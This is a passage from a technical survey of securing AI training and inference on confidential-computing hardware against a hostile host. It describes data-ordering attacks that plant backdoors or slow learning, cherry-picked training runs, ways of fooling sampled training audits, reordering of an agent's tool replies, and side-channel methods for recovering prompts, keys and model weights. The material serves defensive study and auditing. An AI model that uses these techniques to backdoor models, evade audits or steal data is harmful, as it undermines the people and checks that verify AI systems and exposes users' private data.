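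A guest can avoid the problem by loading the whole dataset into protected memory and hashing it once, but datasets for training language models are often too large for this. The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, takes up more than 800 GB. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs usually leave such datasets on disk and read records as needed, so the host can interfere with every read.

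### Attacks that change only the order of the data

Programs normally draw training batches at random so that the peculiarities of one batch tend to cancel those of another. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) showed what an attacker can do by taking away this randomness, without altering the dataset or the model's design. The attacks take three forms:

- Reordering keeps every batch intact but changes the sequence of batches.
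- Reshuffling moves individual examples between batches, so that one batch might contain only unusual cases.
- Replacing keeps some examples out of training and repeats others in their place.

To choose an order, the attacker ranks the examples by how badly the model, or a similar model of the attacker's own, performs on them. Shumailov and colleagues found that a hostile order could prevent a model from learning, and that a single pass in such an order could undo earlier progress. They could also plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, by selecting batches of ordinary examples whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned examples. However, reordering whole batches had little effect when the program drew new batches for every pass.

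*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) helps to explain these results. It considers an attacker who knows everything about the problem and picks the order of the examples in every pass. For a well-behaved class of problems, training still converges whatever order the attacker picks, but more slowly than with random shuffling. The proof assumes that each example appears exactly once per pass, so its guarantee doesn't cover a host that leaves examples out, which makes omission the more serious threat.

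Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in the most recent follow-up, *Let the Neurons Die*. They attacked a small network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative and can then stop learning. From a pool of 5,000 handwritten digits, they picked 100 chosen to push one layer's weights down as far as possible, and placed them ahead of the rest of the 60,000 training images. After five passes, the network classified 95.04% of test images correctly, compared with 95.93% after normal training. They ran each condition only once, and moving 50 images did less damage than moving 20, so part of the difference may be chance.

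Adding data did far more harm. When Li and colleagues inserted 200 synthetic images, all with the same label, accuracy ended at 86–88% in most conditions, even though the trainer shuffled the enlarged dataset. Shuffling inside the guest doesn't prevent this harm, so the guest also has to know exactly which records belong in the dataset.

A host that reorders, repeats or leaves out data can spoil a model more easily than it can steer it to an exact set of weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) tested whether someone could reproduce another party's model by reordering real data. It measured how far each training example would move the weights towards the target and concluded that the approach was unlikely to work. A backdoor is an easier goal because many different sets of weights can contain it.

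All these attacks require knowledge that a host may not have. A cloud operator who sees only encrypted records cannot rank them, though it may know which hospital a file came from and drop that file. It can do more with a public dataset stored in its published order. A developer who runs its own data centre knows the data, the model and the code, so an auditor has to take ordering attacks fully seriously.

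### Runs that finish only when the host likes the result

Training results depend partly on random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the data. A host can exploit this by starting many runs, stopping or hiding those with unwelcome results, and presenting the one it likes, which is a genuine run with a valid attestation report.

Suppose a lender's model must pass a regulator's fairness test, and a run passes by luck 5% of the time. If each run is independent, the chance that at least one of n runs passes is:

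1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If each run has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 runs passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It reaches 90% with 45 runs and 99% with 90. A regulator who sees only the passing model might reasonably conclude that the lender's method is fair, even though it fails 19 times out of 20.

Reporting only the best of several runs also inflates benchmark scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A training method whose accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point across runs would look almost a full point better than it is.

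The host may not need to complete all 20 runs. It can abandon a run as soon as the early results look poor. If it can restore checkpoints, it can also train once to the 90% mark and then try 20 different endings, which takes as much compute as 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.9 full runs. The rollback defences described earlier would stop the host from retrying from a checkpoint, but not from abandoning runs early.

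Threat models that exclude denial of service tend to leave out selective completion, because each abandoned run looks like an ordinary stoppage. The host can choose between runs only if it learns how each one turned out. If the guest encrypts the results so that only an independent customer can read them, an operator with no other source of information has little basis for choosing. The risk is greatest when the operator benefits from the result, as when a developer audits its own model.

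### Building a training record

No single check prevents all of this, but a designer can combine several so that each closes a gap left by the others.

1. Commit to the inputs. Before training, the data's owners publish the root of a hash tree over all the records, along with hashes of the code, settings and starting weights. Nobody can then change any of these unnoticed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also commits to the preprocessing code and the rules for which data are eligible. This matters because a filter in the code can remove a group's records as effectively as a hostile disk can.
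2. Register the run. An outside log gives the run a number before it starts, and the key server releases the data's key only to a registered run. A run that never finishes stays in the log as a failed attempt.
3. Draw the seed. Only now does the log or another outside source supply the random seed that determines the starting weights, if the run starts from scratch, and the order of the data.
4. Check each record's position. The owner includes the dataset's identity and the record's index in the data that the check value covers. The guest uses the seed to decide which index it needs, and stops if the record it receives has a different one. Graphcore's ITX does much the same with its numbered blocks.
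5. Chain the steps. After each step, the guest adds the step number, the indices in the batch and a fingerprint of the new weights to a hash chain, like the one LCM keeps for requests.
6. Close the run. The guest signs a last entry containing the number of steps and the hash of the final weights, and sends it to the log. Otherwise the host could cut off the end of the chain, and what remained would still look valid.

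It is easy to set the seed for the data order at the wrong time. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) derives the seed from the dataset, so changing one bit of one record produces an entirely different order. This prevents a trainer from choosing the order directly. But if the dataset alone determined the seed, a dishonest trainer could keep making trivial changes to one record until one produced a convenient order. Adding a random value that nobody knew at the time of the commitment prevents this search. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes its seed from the previous block of a blockchain. A trainer who has prepared a model in advance must then train again, because the earlier run used the wrong random numbers.

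A public seed also helps an auditor check a developer's claim that it did not use certain data. A trainer might use a batch containing a patient's record, then claim to have used a different batch with nearly the same gradient. *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that verifiable randomness leaves few substitutes to choose from. With 60,000 examples in batches of 100, each pass contains only 600 batches, whereas a trainer free to compose its own could search through far more. *zkUnlearner* does not prove that the 600 never include a suitable substitute.

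To confirm that the recorded steps produced the recorded weights, someone has to repeat at least some of the steps. Different GPUs round numbers differently, so an honest repeat may not produce the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer log certain rounding decisions, which another party can follow when replaying the run. The trainer also builds a hash tree over its checkpoints so the two parties can compare them.

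Registration needs a rule for crashes. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) allows one attempt per registered random number and rejects any run that stops early. That rule is simple and closes the loophole, but hardware failures often interrupt long runs on large clusters. A more practical rule would let an interrupted run resume under its original number, but only from its latest checkpoint.

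### Missing requests, old answers and substituted models

During inference, the host can withhold a request, return an old answer, or send the request to a different model. TLS detects replayed messages within one connection, but many services queue requests or process them overnight, after the connection has closed.

Each client gives every request a sequence number and a fresh random number. The guest returns a signed reply containing the answer, both numbers, and hashes of the request, the model and the model's settings. The client can then reject yesterday's forecast, which has the wrong random number, and an answer from a cheaper model, which has the wrong model hash.

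Sequence numbers also reveal some omissions. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 transfers to a fraud detector and receives 998 results. The bank can see which two are missing and hold those transfers, but it can't tell whether the host withheld the requests, withheld the replies or crashed. If the bank sends a request again, it should reuse the original number so that the guest can return its saved answer instead of processing the request twice.

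Selective completion is a problem here too, because most language models choose their words partly at random. An operator could run one prompt many times and deliver only the reply it prefers. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish random challenges that expire, which limits the time for cherry-picking. They also suggest asking for evidence about a whole conversation instead of one answer, so that the verifier can see the earlier exchanges. Request numbers can rule out repeats only if they are kept in the same rollback-proof store as query quotas.

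AI agents create a further opportunity. An agent may ask several tools for information at once, and the host can delay some of the replies so that the model reads them in a chosen order. Sequence numbers don't expose this, because replies to simultaneous requests can legitimately arrive in any order. *ChronosAttack* (2026) evaluates four defences:

- wait for all the results and present them in a fixed order;
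- put them in a new random order for each decision;
- ask the model to decide several times using different orders, and accept only a sufficiently large majority;
- summarise each result separately, then give the model the summaries in a fixed order.

Each of these defences stops the attacker from choosing the order, but the order used instead can also affect the decision. A fixed order might happen to favour the answer the attacker wants. *ChronosAttack* therefore evaluates a defence by whether the attacker's preferred decision becomes more or less common than it would be without an attack.

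Checking for a substituted model takes time because the guest has to hash all the weights. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes. They also warn that someone could change the weights between the check on the CPU and their use on the GPU. A confidential VM that keeps the checked copy in private memory and sends it over an authenticated link already removes most of that risk. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU, which is faster, but the hardware proof that the GPU computed the hash correctly depends on TDX Connect. An operator who keeps one model loaded for weeks can hash it once at loading and reuse the result in every reply.

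### Omissions that only an outsider can detect

A complete and correctly signed record gives no evidence about events that never reached the guest. Only someone who knows from another source what should have happened can detect them.

| Omission | Why the record still looks complete | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Records left out before the commitment | The hash tree covers only what someone put into it | A contributor who asks for proof that its records are in the tree |
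| A run that nobody registered | The log has no entry for it | Someone who can account for the computing time |
| The last entries of a log | All the earlier entries remain valid | Anyone who holds a later entry or the final count |
| A request that never arrived | The guest had nothing to record | The user who sent it |

Unregistered runs are the hardest of these to handle. A key server can prevent them when it controls the only key to the data, but a developer working in its own data centre already has the data. If the seed is drawn after registration, the developer cannot register a run whose lucky result it has already seen. It can still try 50 datasets or settings in unregistered runs and register only the most flattering combination. To count these attempts, an auditor needs independent evidence of what the developer's machines were doing.

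### Checking a sample of the work

A guest that can't trust the accelerator can check it by repeating some of its work. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) describes a system that does this, designed before GPUs had confidential modes. An SGX enclave picks the batches and supplies all the randomness, and an untrusted GPU computes the gradients. The enclave applies the gradients to the weights and later recomputes a random sample of the steps. If it finds a wrong result, it does not sign the model.

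Sampling only works if the attacker has to cheat often. Let B be the number of steps, p_c the probability that a step is corrupt, and p_i the desired probability of catching the attacker. GOAT must check each step with a probability above:

(1/B) × [log(1 − p_i) / log(1 − p_c) − 1]

Suppose the enclave must have a 99.9% chance of detecting corruption in a run of 10,000 steps. If the attacker corrupts 1% of the steps, the enclave has to check about 7% of them. If the attacker needs to corrupt only 0.1%, the enclave has to check 69%, so sampling avoids much less of the checking work.

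GOAT therefore also limits how far one step can move the weights, by clipping every gradient to a narrow range. Planting a backdoor then takes many corrupt steps, which gives the enclave more chances to detect at least one of them. In tests against backdoor attacks on image classifiers, GOAT was 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely inside the enclave. It protects integrity but not confidentiality, because the GPU receives the training data in plaintext. It also assumes that the attacks tested are close to the best available. An attack that needed fewer corrupt steps would require more checking.

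### PAL\*M and Training Witnesses

PAL\*M and Training Witnesses produce evidence about a training run that others can check later. PAL\*M relies on trusted hardware to run the whole job correctly, while Training Witnesses lets an untrusted trainer do the work and repeats a small part of it.

PAL\*M runs inside a TDX guest with an H100. For each job, it hashes the inputs, the outputs and the operation's name, and puts the hashes in the attestation report alongside evidence about the GPU. An ordinary hash doesn't work for a dataset that stays on the host's disk, because the program reads the records in random order and the hash would differ every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead use a multiset hash, which converts each record and its index into a large number, multiplies these numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

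This toy example uses the prime 11. Suppose that hashing records A, B and C with their positions 1, 2 and 3 gives 3, 5 and 7. Their product, in any order, is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the guest asks for position 2 and the host returns A, the guest hashes A with position 2 and gets a different number, say 8. The product is then 3 × 8 × 7 = 168, which leaves a remainder of 3 and doesn't match the original 6.

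This method requires the guest to read every record exactly once, so it does not suit a job that uses only part of a dataset. It reveals a problem only when someone compares the final hash, perhaps after days of wasted training, whereas an index inside each record's authenticated data exposes the problem immediately. The hash is also the same for every reading order, so a verifier who cares about the order has to rely on the seed and the attested program.

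Chantasantitam and colleagues express overhead as a share of the total time with PAL\*M running, which makes large slowdowns look smaller. The table instead compares their measured times directly. For jobs that used a dataset, it gives the times with the dataset read from disk.

| Job | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
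| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Chat sessions with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Calculating statistics on a dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
| Single questions to Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 199% |

Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the job. That is negligible in fine-tuning, where the model spends about 311 milliseconds on each record, but not when a program only counts words. Answering a single question is slow mostly because the system hashes 15 GB of weights for a short task.

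In Training Witnesses, a recorder beside the training program writes a signed, chained entry for every step, with fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and batch. To keep this fast, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result. After the recorder commits to an entry, a random draw selects that step for replay with 1% probability, so the trainer can't tell in advance which steps are safe to falsify.

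The record also lets a verifier search for particular text, for example to confirm that a benchmark's questions were not in the training data. The record stores hashes of short passages, so a search should find exact copies but not paraphrases.

In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, Liu and Sharma detected inserted, removed and substituted data almost every time, at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. For the largest model, recording slowed training by at most 19% and used up to 11% more memory. They also tried to modify a model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint exposed every attempt.

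Replaying 1% of steps misses a single altered step 99% of the time, and the chance of detection reaches 99% only when an attacker alters at least 459 steps. Liu and Sharma argue that an attacker would need about 100 full training runs to get a falsified one accepted, but by their formula this is true only if the attacker alters about 458 steps. An attacker who needs to alter only ten would succeed on the first run 90% of the time. Clipping the gradients, as GOAT does, would help by making a few altered steps less useful to the attacker.

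Their phrase "without trusting the trainer" also needs qualifying, because the verifier has to trust the recorder. In the strict version, a cryptographic proof shows that the recorder ran correctly. The faster version they tested relies on obfuscation, which makes the recorder's code hard to understand or modify. They assume that the trainer has only ordinary user privileges and cannot copy or alter that code. A hostile hypervisor can watch every instruction and rewrite the recorder's memory, so this assumption does not hold for the threat considered here.

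| | PAL\*M | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Controls the host and hypervisor | Controls the training script, data, memory and storage as an ordinary user |
| Must be trusted | TDX, the H100 and the attested program | The recorder, through obfuscation or a cryptographic proof |
| Evidence | Hashes of a job's inputs and outputs | A chained entry for every step, with 1% replayed |
| Main weakness | A forged attestation report | A few altered steps, or a compromised recorder |

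If the recorder ran inside a confidential VM, the TEE would protect it from the host, and the record would let an auditor examine individual steps instead of one hash for the whole job. This setup would not help if the host could forge attestation reports, as TEE.fail and DDRop allow on TDX. In that case, the auditor would need to keep copies of the data and some checkpoints, and replay a sample of steps on separate hardware.

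Both systems also start from a model that someone else may have trained. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the starting weights but assume that any hidden information in them would be visible on inspection. A backdoor present before fine-tuning would pass verification, since every recorded step would be genuine. PAL\*M can link the evidence for successive jobs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its original training if every stage produced a report.

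Neither system has been shown to work on a large cluster. Chantasantitam and colleagues used one GPU and leave distributed training to future work, while Liu and Sharma's largest test used two. A developer training across thousands of GPUs would have to combine records from all of them and handle machines that fail or join partway through. The overhead of doing so is hard to estimate from the published results.

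## Limiting what the host learns by observation

A host can learn about a job without tampering with it or reading the guest's memory. The hypervisor can see when the guest runs, which pages it accesses and how much data it sends.

These side channels threaten integrity as well as secrecy because the leaked secrets include keys. A host that learns the guest's TLS key can impersonate the guest to its users. If it learns the disk key, it can decrypt a checkpoint, change the weights and re-encrypt the file, and the altered file will pass the guest's integrity check.

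### What the hypervisor can still see

- Page faults. The hypervisor can make a page temporarily unavailable. When the guest next uses that page, the processor stops the guest and tells the hypervisor which page it needed. By repeating this, the hypervisor gets a list of the pages the guest used, in order.
- Caches. The guest and host share the processor's caches, which hold recently used data in 64-byte lines. By timing its own memory accesses, the host can work out which lines the guest has used. A 4 KiB page contains 64 lines, so this is much more precise than a page fault.
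- Interrupt timing. An interrupt has to wait for the current instruction to finish, so the delay gives a clue about which instruction it was.
- Performance counters. Processors count events such as cache misses to help programmers find slow code. If the host can read the counts for the time when the guest was running, it can tell one calculation from another.
- Ciphertext. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can read the guest's encrypted memory unless ciphertext hiding is on. It cannot decrypt the data, but it can see whether a value has changed. TDX returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.
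- Transfers. The host carries the guest's network, disk and GPU traffic and can record the size and timing of each transfer, including the GPU transfers that Gu and colleagues timed.

Several of these channels work on production servers. AMD describes SNPeek, a toolkit that records them on SEV-SNP and uses machine learning to estimate how much they reveal.

### Recovering prompts from a TDX guest

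The clearest evidence that a host can learn private data by observing an AI workload comes from TDXRay. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used it to recover users' prompts from a language model running in a TDX guest by attacking the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens.

The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table divided into thousands of short lists. A public formula determines which list to search, and the tokenizer reads the entries in that list until it finds a match. The last entry it reads therefore reveals the piece of text. The attack has four steps:

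1. The attacker sends prompts that repeat a single token and looks for the pages whose use rises with the number of repetitions. This shows where the table's entries are in physical memory. It took about six hours for Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens, but the attacker only has to do it once each time the inference program starts.
2. When a victim sends a prompt, the hypervisor blocks those pages. It records each page fault and checks which cache lines the tokenizer used.
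3. The attacker matches the lines to tokens. If one line holds two entries, the formula usually shows which of them belongs to the list being searched.
4. Another language model removes the extra fragments that the tokenizer looked up along the way.

Hornetz and colleagues tested this attack on 500 questions, observing each one only once. They recovered 287 perfectly from Llama 3.2 and 316 from Gemma 3. In a second test, the prompts contained invented personal details, and the attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the prompts to Llama and 93.6% of those to Gemma. Tokenizing a question under attack took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

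The tested model ran entirely on a CPU, but moving it to a confidential GPU would not help, because tokenization usually stays on the CPU. Encrypting the weights would not help either, since the attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, which is often public. The test guest had a single processor core, and a server that tokenizes many prompts at once might be harder to trace. But the host delivers the prompts, so it could hold back everyone else's until the victim's had been tokenized alone.

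Earlier attacks, on systems without a TEE, recovered text through CPU caches. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu et al., 2025) describes a spy program that ran on the same machine and recovered both prompts and replies. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Cache Side Channel Attacks on LLMs* (2025), a single observation in the Spill The Beans attack revealed 80–90% of a randomly generated access key but only 40% of ordinary English text.

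### Single-stepping

In single-stepping, the host sets a timer to interrupt the guest after every instruction. This makes the other channels far more precise. The host can check the cache after each instruction and see exactly what that instruction used, instead of the combined effect of a thousand instructions. It can also record the ciphertext after every write.

When Intel's TDX module detects suspiciously frequent interruptions, it defends the guest by letting it run for a random number of instructions before returning control to the host. Hornetz and colleagues recount that researchers first evaded the detector by slowing the processor down, and that Intel responded by counting instructions instead of measuring time. A later attack, *TDXploit*, bypassed the new version. The random numbers depend on state that all guests on a core share, so an attacker can run a guest on the same core,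 learn the state and predict how many instructions the victim will run.

TDXploit takes 3.7 milliseconds per instruction, so a million instructions take about an hour and a billion take 43 days. Stepping through a large model's whole calculation is therefore impractical. An attacker would instead use page faults to find a short, valuable piece of code and step through only that. The TDXploit paper demonstrates the attack on the OpenSSL code that creates digital signatures. Combined with a cache attack, TDXploit also leaked, from a single observation, the secret used to generate one-time login passwords. An operator who had that secret and an administrator's ordinary password could log in to the guest and change anything the administrator can.

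Intel has said it plans to fix the flaw. Until then, a guest can set time limits on sensitive operations, since single-stepping slows them enormously. On AMD, the SEV-Step tool provides single-stepping.

### Skyfall

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, reads data left inside an AMD processor. Constant-time code cannot prevent Skyfall, because the attack reads secret values directly instead of inferring them from the program's behaviour.

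A shortcut in the processor's fastest data cache can leak data. A piece of data can be in any of several slots, and checking all of them would take too long. The processor therefore predicts the slot from a micro-tag, a short hash of the address, and checks the full address afterwards. If two addresses have the same micro-tag, the processor may briefly use the wrong data. Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025, can reveal such data through the timing of later instructions.

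Those attacks used micro-tags derived from virtual addresses, which are the addresses programs use. The researchers' *SKYFALL* page explains that the processor also derives micro-tags from physical addresses and from addresses used only inside the CPU. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address in its own memory that matches the physical address of a guest's data.

The attack on a guest also relies on the processor skipping its usual cleanup when a guest fails to start. If the hypervisor deliberately causes this failure, the part of the guest's saved state that the processor has already loaded stays in the cache, where the hypervisor can read it through a matching micro-tag.

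The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a guest's saved registers and a disk encryption key. To get the key, they modified the test guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. This proves that Skyfall can read a key from the registers, but an attacker would also have to stop an unmodified guest at the right moment. The team says SEV-Step could do this. That is plausible, because SEV-Step is designed to stop a guest at a chosen instruction, but this part of the attack is untested.

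Skyfall can also read guest memory, with limitations, as well as decrypted microcode updates and memory reserved for the server's firmware. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671 and lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026. AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November, and customers have to get the update from their server maker.

### Recovering a model's structure and weights

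Side channels can also expose the model. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) recovered the architecture of neural networks running in SGX enclaves, meaning the number, types and settings of their layers. It single-stepped each network and timed every instruction. Different kinds of layer call different functions, which produce recognisable sequences of timings.

The attack recovered architectures with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the software library. The attacker must know the library and its version, and be able to run the model repeatedly to average out noise. The attack doesn't recover the weights, so it would be of little use against a model whose architecture is already public.

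*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from a network in SGX. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Some implementations of this function access different memory depending on the sum, and the host can observe those accesses.

A simplified example shows how this can reveal a weight. Suppose a unit computes wx + b, where w is the weight, b the bias and x an input the attacker chooses. The function uses a new page when the sum reaches 3 and another when it reaches 9. If the attacker sees these changes at x = 1 and x = 4, then w + b = 3 and 4w + b = 9, so w is 2 and b is 1. Later layers are harder to attack because the attacker does not choose their inputs directly.

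HyperTheft uses visible ciphertext. AMD's memory encryption turns a value v into the ciphertext

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

where P is the encryption function, m is a mask calculated from the memory address, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Like the Intel encryption that TEE.fail exploited, this is deterministic, so the host can recognise a repeated value. A neural network repeatedly updates running totals in memory. If an update adds zero, the total and its ciphertext stay the same, and the host sees a repeat. The pattern of repeats depends partly on the weights.

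*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to convert a pattern of repeated ciphertexts into weights for a substitute model that performs the same task, without recovering each original weight exactly. Across more than 8,000 sets of weights, the substitutes were 77–97% accurate. The attacker needs to observe a yes-or-no classifier only once, and does not need to know its structure or have examples of its training data.

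These results cover classification and numerical prediction, such as recognising disease in X-rays. A substitute that gives the right diagnosis most of the time is far from a copy of a large language model, so HyperTheft is weak evidence that a host could steal one. HyperTheft also creates a risk to integrity, because an attacker with a working substitute can calculate which bits of the original matter most and target them with Rowhammer. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same channel to recover a network's inputs.

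The experiments differ in how closely they match a current confidential VM:

| Attack | What it recovered | Target |
|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Prompts | Language models in TDX on a current Xeon 6 |
| TDXploit | Cryptographic and login secrets | TDX |
| Skyfall | Registers and a disk key | SEV-SNP, with a modified guest kernel for the disk key |
| Park and colleagues | Model architecture | SGX |
| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | Weights and biases | SGX |
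| HyperTheft | Weights for a substitute model | AMD SEV with visible ciphertext |
| Gao and colleagues | Prompts and replies | Local language models without a TEE |
| Spill The Beans | Generated text and access keys | Language models without a TEE |

None of these attacks recovered weights from a GPU in confidential mode. Those that targeted weights observed calculations on a CPU, and most AI servers do those calculations on the GPU, using its own memory. But GPUs may have their own side channels. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs have traditionally exposed performance counters more openly than CPUs, so a customer should confirm that the host cannot read them in confidential mode.

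### Inferring topics from encrypted replies

A chatbot usually sends its reply a few words at a time. TLS encrypts the words but does not normally hide each message's length. If the chatbot sends each token in its own message, an observer can work out the length of each token and compare the sequence of lengths with likely sentences.

The timing of messages also reveals information. Many inference systems use a small model to guess the next few words, which speeds up predictable text more than unusual text. Carlini and Nasr, cited by Hornetz and colleagues, measured response times and found that someone watching the network could learn limited information, such as the topic of a conversation. Their observer did not control the host, but a hostile host can make at least the same measurements because a TEE does not change the size or timing of network messages.

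Other users can exploit response times too. Inference software often caches its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way, which makes the second reply faster. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how an attacker can guess a prompt one token at a time, using faster replies to confirm each guess. The host can do this by posing as a customer. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but the server then has to repeat work on instructions that many customers share.

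### Defences and their costs

A developer who follows AMD's and Intel's advice on side channels has to replace the tokenizer's ordinary table with an oblivious one, which makes every lookup appear the same to the host. Hornetz and colleagues found that such a table made lookups 53 to 369 times slower on a desktop processor outside TDX. Each lookup still took only microseconds, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take a few milliseconds longer. *OTRO* (2026) proposes another oblivious tokenizer, built on oblivious RAM, which rearranges data in memory so that the locations a program reads do not reveal which item it is looking up.

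An oblivious tokenizer protects text only during tokenization. The program that turns the model's output back into text can still leak the reply, and a content filter on the CPU could leak both the prompt and the reply. A specification should therefore list every program that handles either one in readable form and require testing each program for leaks.

Constant-time code still writes values to memory, so software changes do not close the ciphertext channel. On AMD, a customer can require Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding turned on, which may mean paying for newer servers. Ciphertext hiding does not stop an interposer, as TEE.fail showed. Zen 5 can also hide the guest's performance counts from the host, but this makes it harder for the operator to diagnose a slow guest.

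The guest can use its own counters to look for an attack, since TDXRay causes unusually many page faults and cache misses. But TDXRay needs to see a prompt only once, so the alarm may come after the prompt has leaked. Turning off SMT does not stop TDXRay either, because the host can check the cache on the same core after each page fault. A better solution would be a setting that stops the hypervisor from blocking pages, which TDX does not have. Many guests do not need the features that depend on blocking, such as moving to another server while running.

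The server can hide the length and timing of individual tokens in network traffic by sending text in blocks of a fixed size at fixed intervals. For example, if a model generates 50 tokens a second, averaging four bytes each, the server can send the 100 or so bytes of new text every half second, padded to 256 bytes. This adds a delay of up to half a second and uses about two and a half times as much data, which is still only 512 bytes a second. To disguise the total length, the server can keep sending empty blocks after the reply ends.

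Padding the network traffic works better against an eavesdropper than against the host, which can also watch the guest exchange data with the GPU for each token. To hide the length of a reply from the host, the GPU would have to keep generating dummy tokens, and making a 120-token reply look like a 500-token one would take more than four times as many generation steps. Processing many users' requests together takes less computation and makes it harder to tell which transfers belong to which user, but the host can defeat this by letting only one user's request through. A guest could refuse to start until it had a full batch, but users would wait longer at quiet times and the host could fill the batch with its own requests.

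## Operating a deployment as new flaws are found

A design that passes every check when it is approved can become unsafe a month later, when someone finds a new flaw in the processor. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in one round of announcements in November 2026. These included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. The relying party therefore has to keep deciding which machines may hold its keys.

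### Setting a minimum firmware version

The lowest version that a key server accepts in an attestation report is called a firmware floor. AMD's reports give separate version numbers for several components, including the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode, and the key server has to check each one. The numbers also differ between processor series. For Fabricked, which corrupts the table of page owners at startup, AMD lists the following minimum values, converted here from hexadecimal:

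| EPYC series | Minimum SNP version | Date AMD gave server makers the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 (Zen 3) | 29, plus a mitigation bit | 2 December 2025 |
| 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| 9005 (Zen 5) | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

A key server that required a minimum version of 28 on every machine would reject a fully patched 9005 reporting version 5. With a minimum of 5, it would accept a 9004 that still had the flaw. The policy needs a separate minimum for each series, and the key server should read the series from AMD's certificate for the chip, since the host could lie about it.

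Version numbers do not cover every fix, and the attestation report also contains mitigation bits, flags that show whether particular fixes are in place. In its May 2026 bulletin on EPYC processors, AMD (2026) lists these bits in a separate column next to the version numbers. For the physical-access flaw that it fixed as an extra layer of defence, AMD lists another flag, the platform info bit. A verifier that compares only version numbers would miss both flags.

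The host might also install new firmware, pass the check and then go back to the old version. AMD lets the host commit to a firmware version, after which it can't return to an earlier one. The attestation report includes both the current and committed versions, and the key server should require both to meet the minimum.

Intel publishes signed lists that assign a status, such as "UpToDate", to each combination of versions. If the host delivers the list, it could supply an old one, so the key server should fetch the list directly from Intel and reject it if it has expired.

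For some platforms, no minimum firmware version is high enough. The software attack on AMD's Milan processors (the 7003 series) can forge attestation reports even for patched firmware, so an owner of valuable weights should refuse the whole series, even though this leaves fewer machines to rent.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws need a new minimum version. AMD gave Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, although the attack forges attestation reports. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives a score of 4.0 to the type of flaw that Staleus exploits. Both scores count as medium. The scoring system lowers a flaw's score if exploiting it requires administrator privileges, but a hostile host already has them. A customer should rank flaws by what the host gains, and deal first with any that let it forge attestation or that expose a guest's memory.

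The party that sets the minimum accepted firmware version usually cannot install the firmware. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator handles firmware updates, while a separate key-release authority chooses the reference values. If the authority raises the minimum before the operator has updated its servers, the service stops. The contract between them should therefore set a deadline for installing security updates and specify what happens to the service if the operator misses it.

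### How long customers were exposed

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025, and AMD published its bulletin 254 days later, on 14 April 2026. There was no fix for roughly the first half of that period. Server makers had one during the second half, but AMD had not yet told customers why they needed it.

Delaying disclosure of a flaw gives honest operators time to update before attackers learn of it. The delay helps less against a hostile operator, who may receive the new firmware months before the customer hears about the flaw and could compare it with the old version to find out what changed.

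Other cases followed a similar schedule. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and agreed with AMD not to publish until 12 May 2026. StackWarp had a longer gap between fix and publication. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, fixes for the latest processors were ready by mid-July 2025, six months before the researchers announced the attack.

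With Mior and Skyfall, part of the fix came after publication or only just before it. The Hacker News gives the dates:

| Attack | Microcode or SEV firmware | Platform firmware for server makers | Attack made public |
|---|---|---|---|
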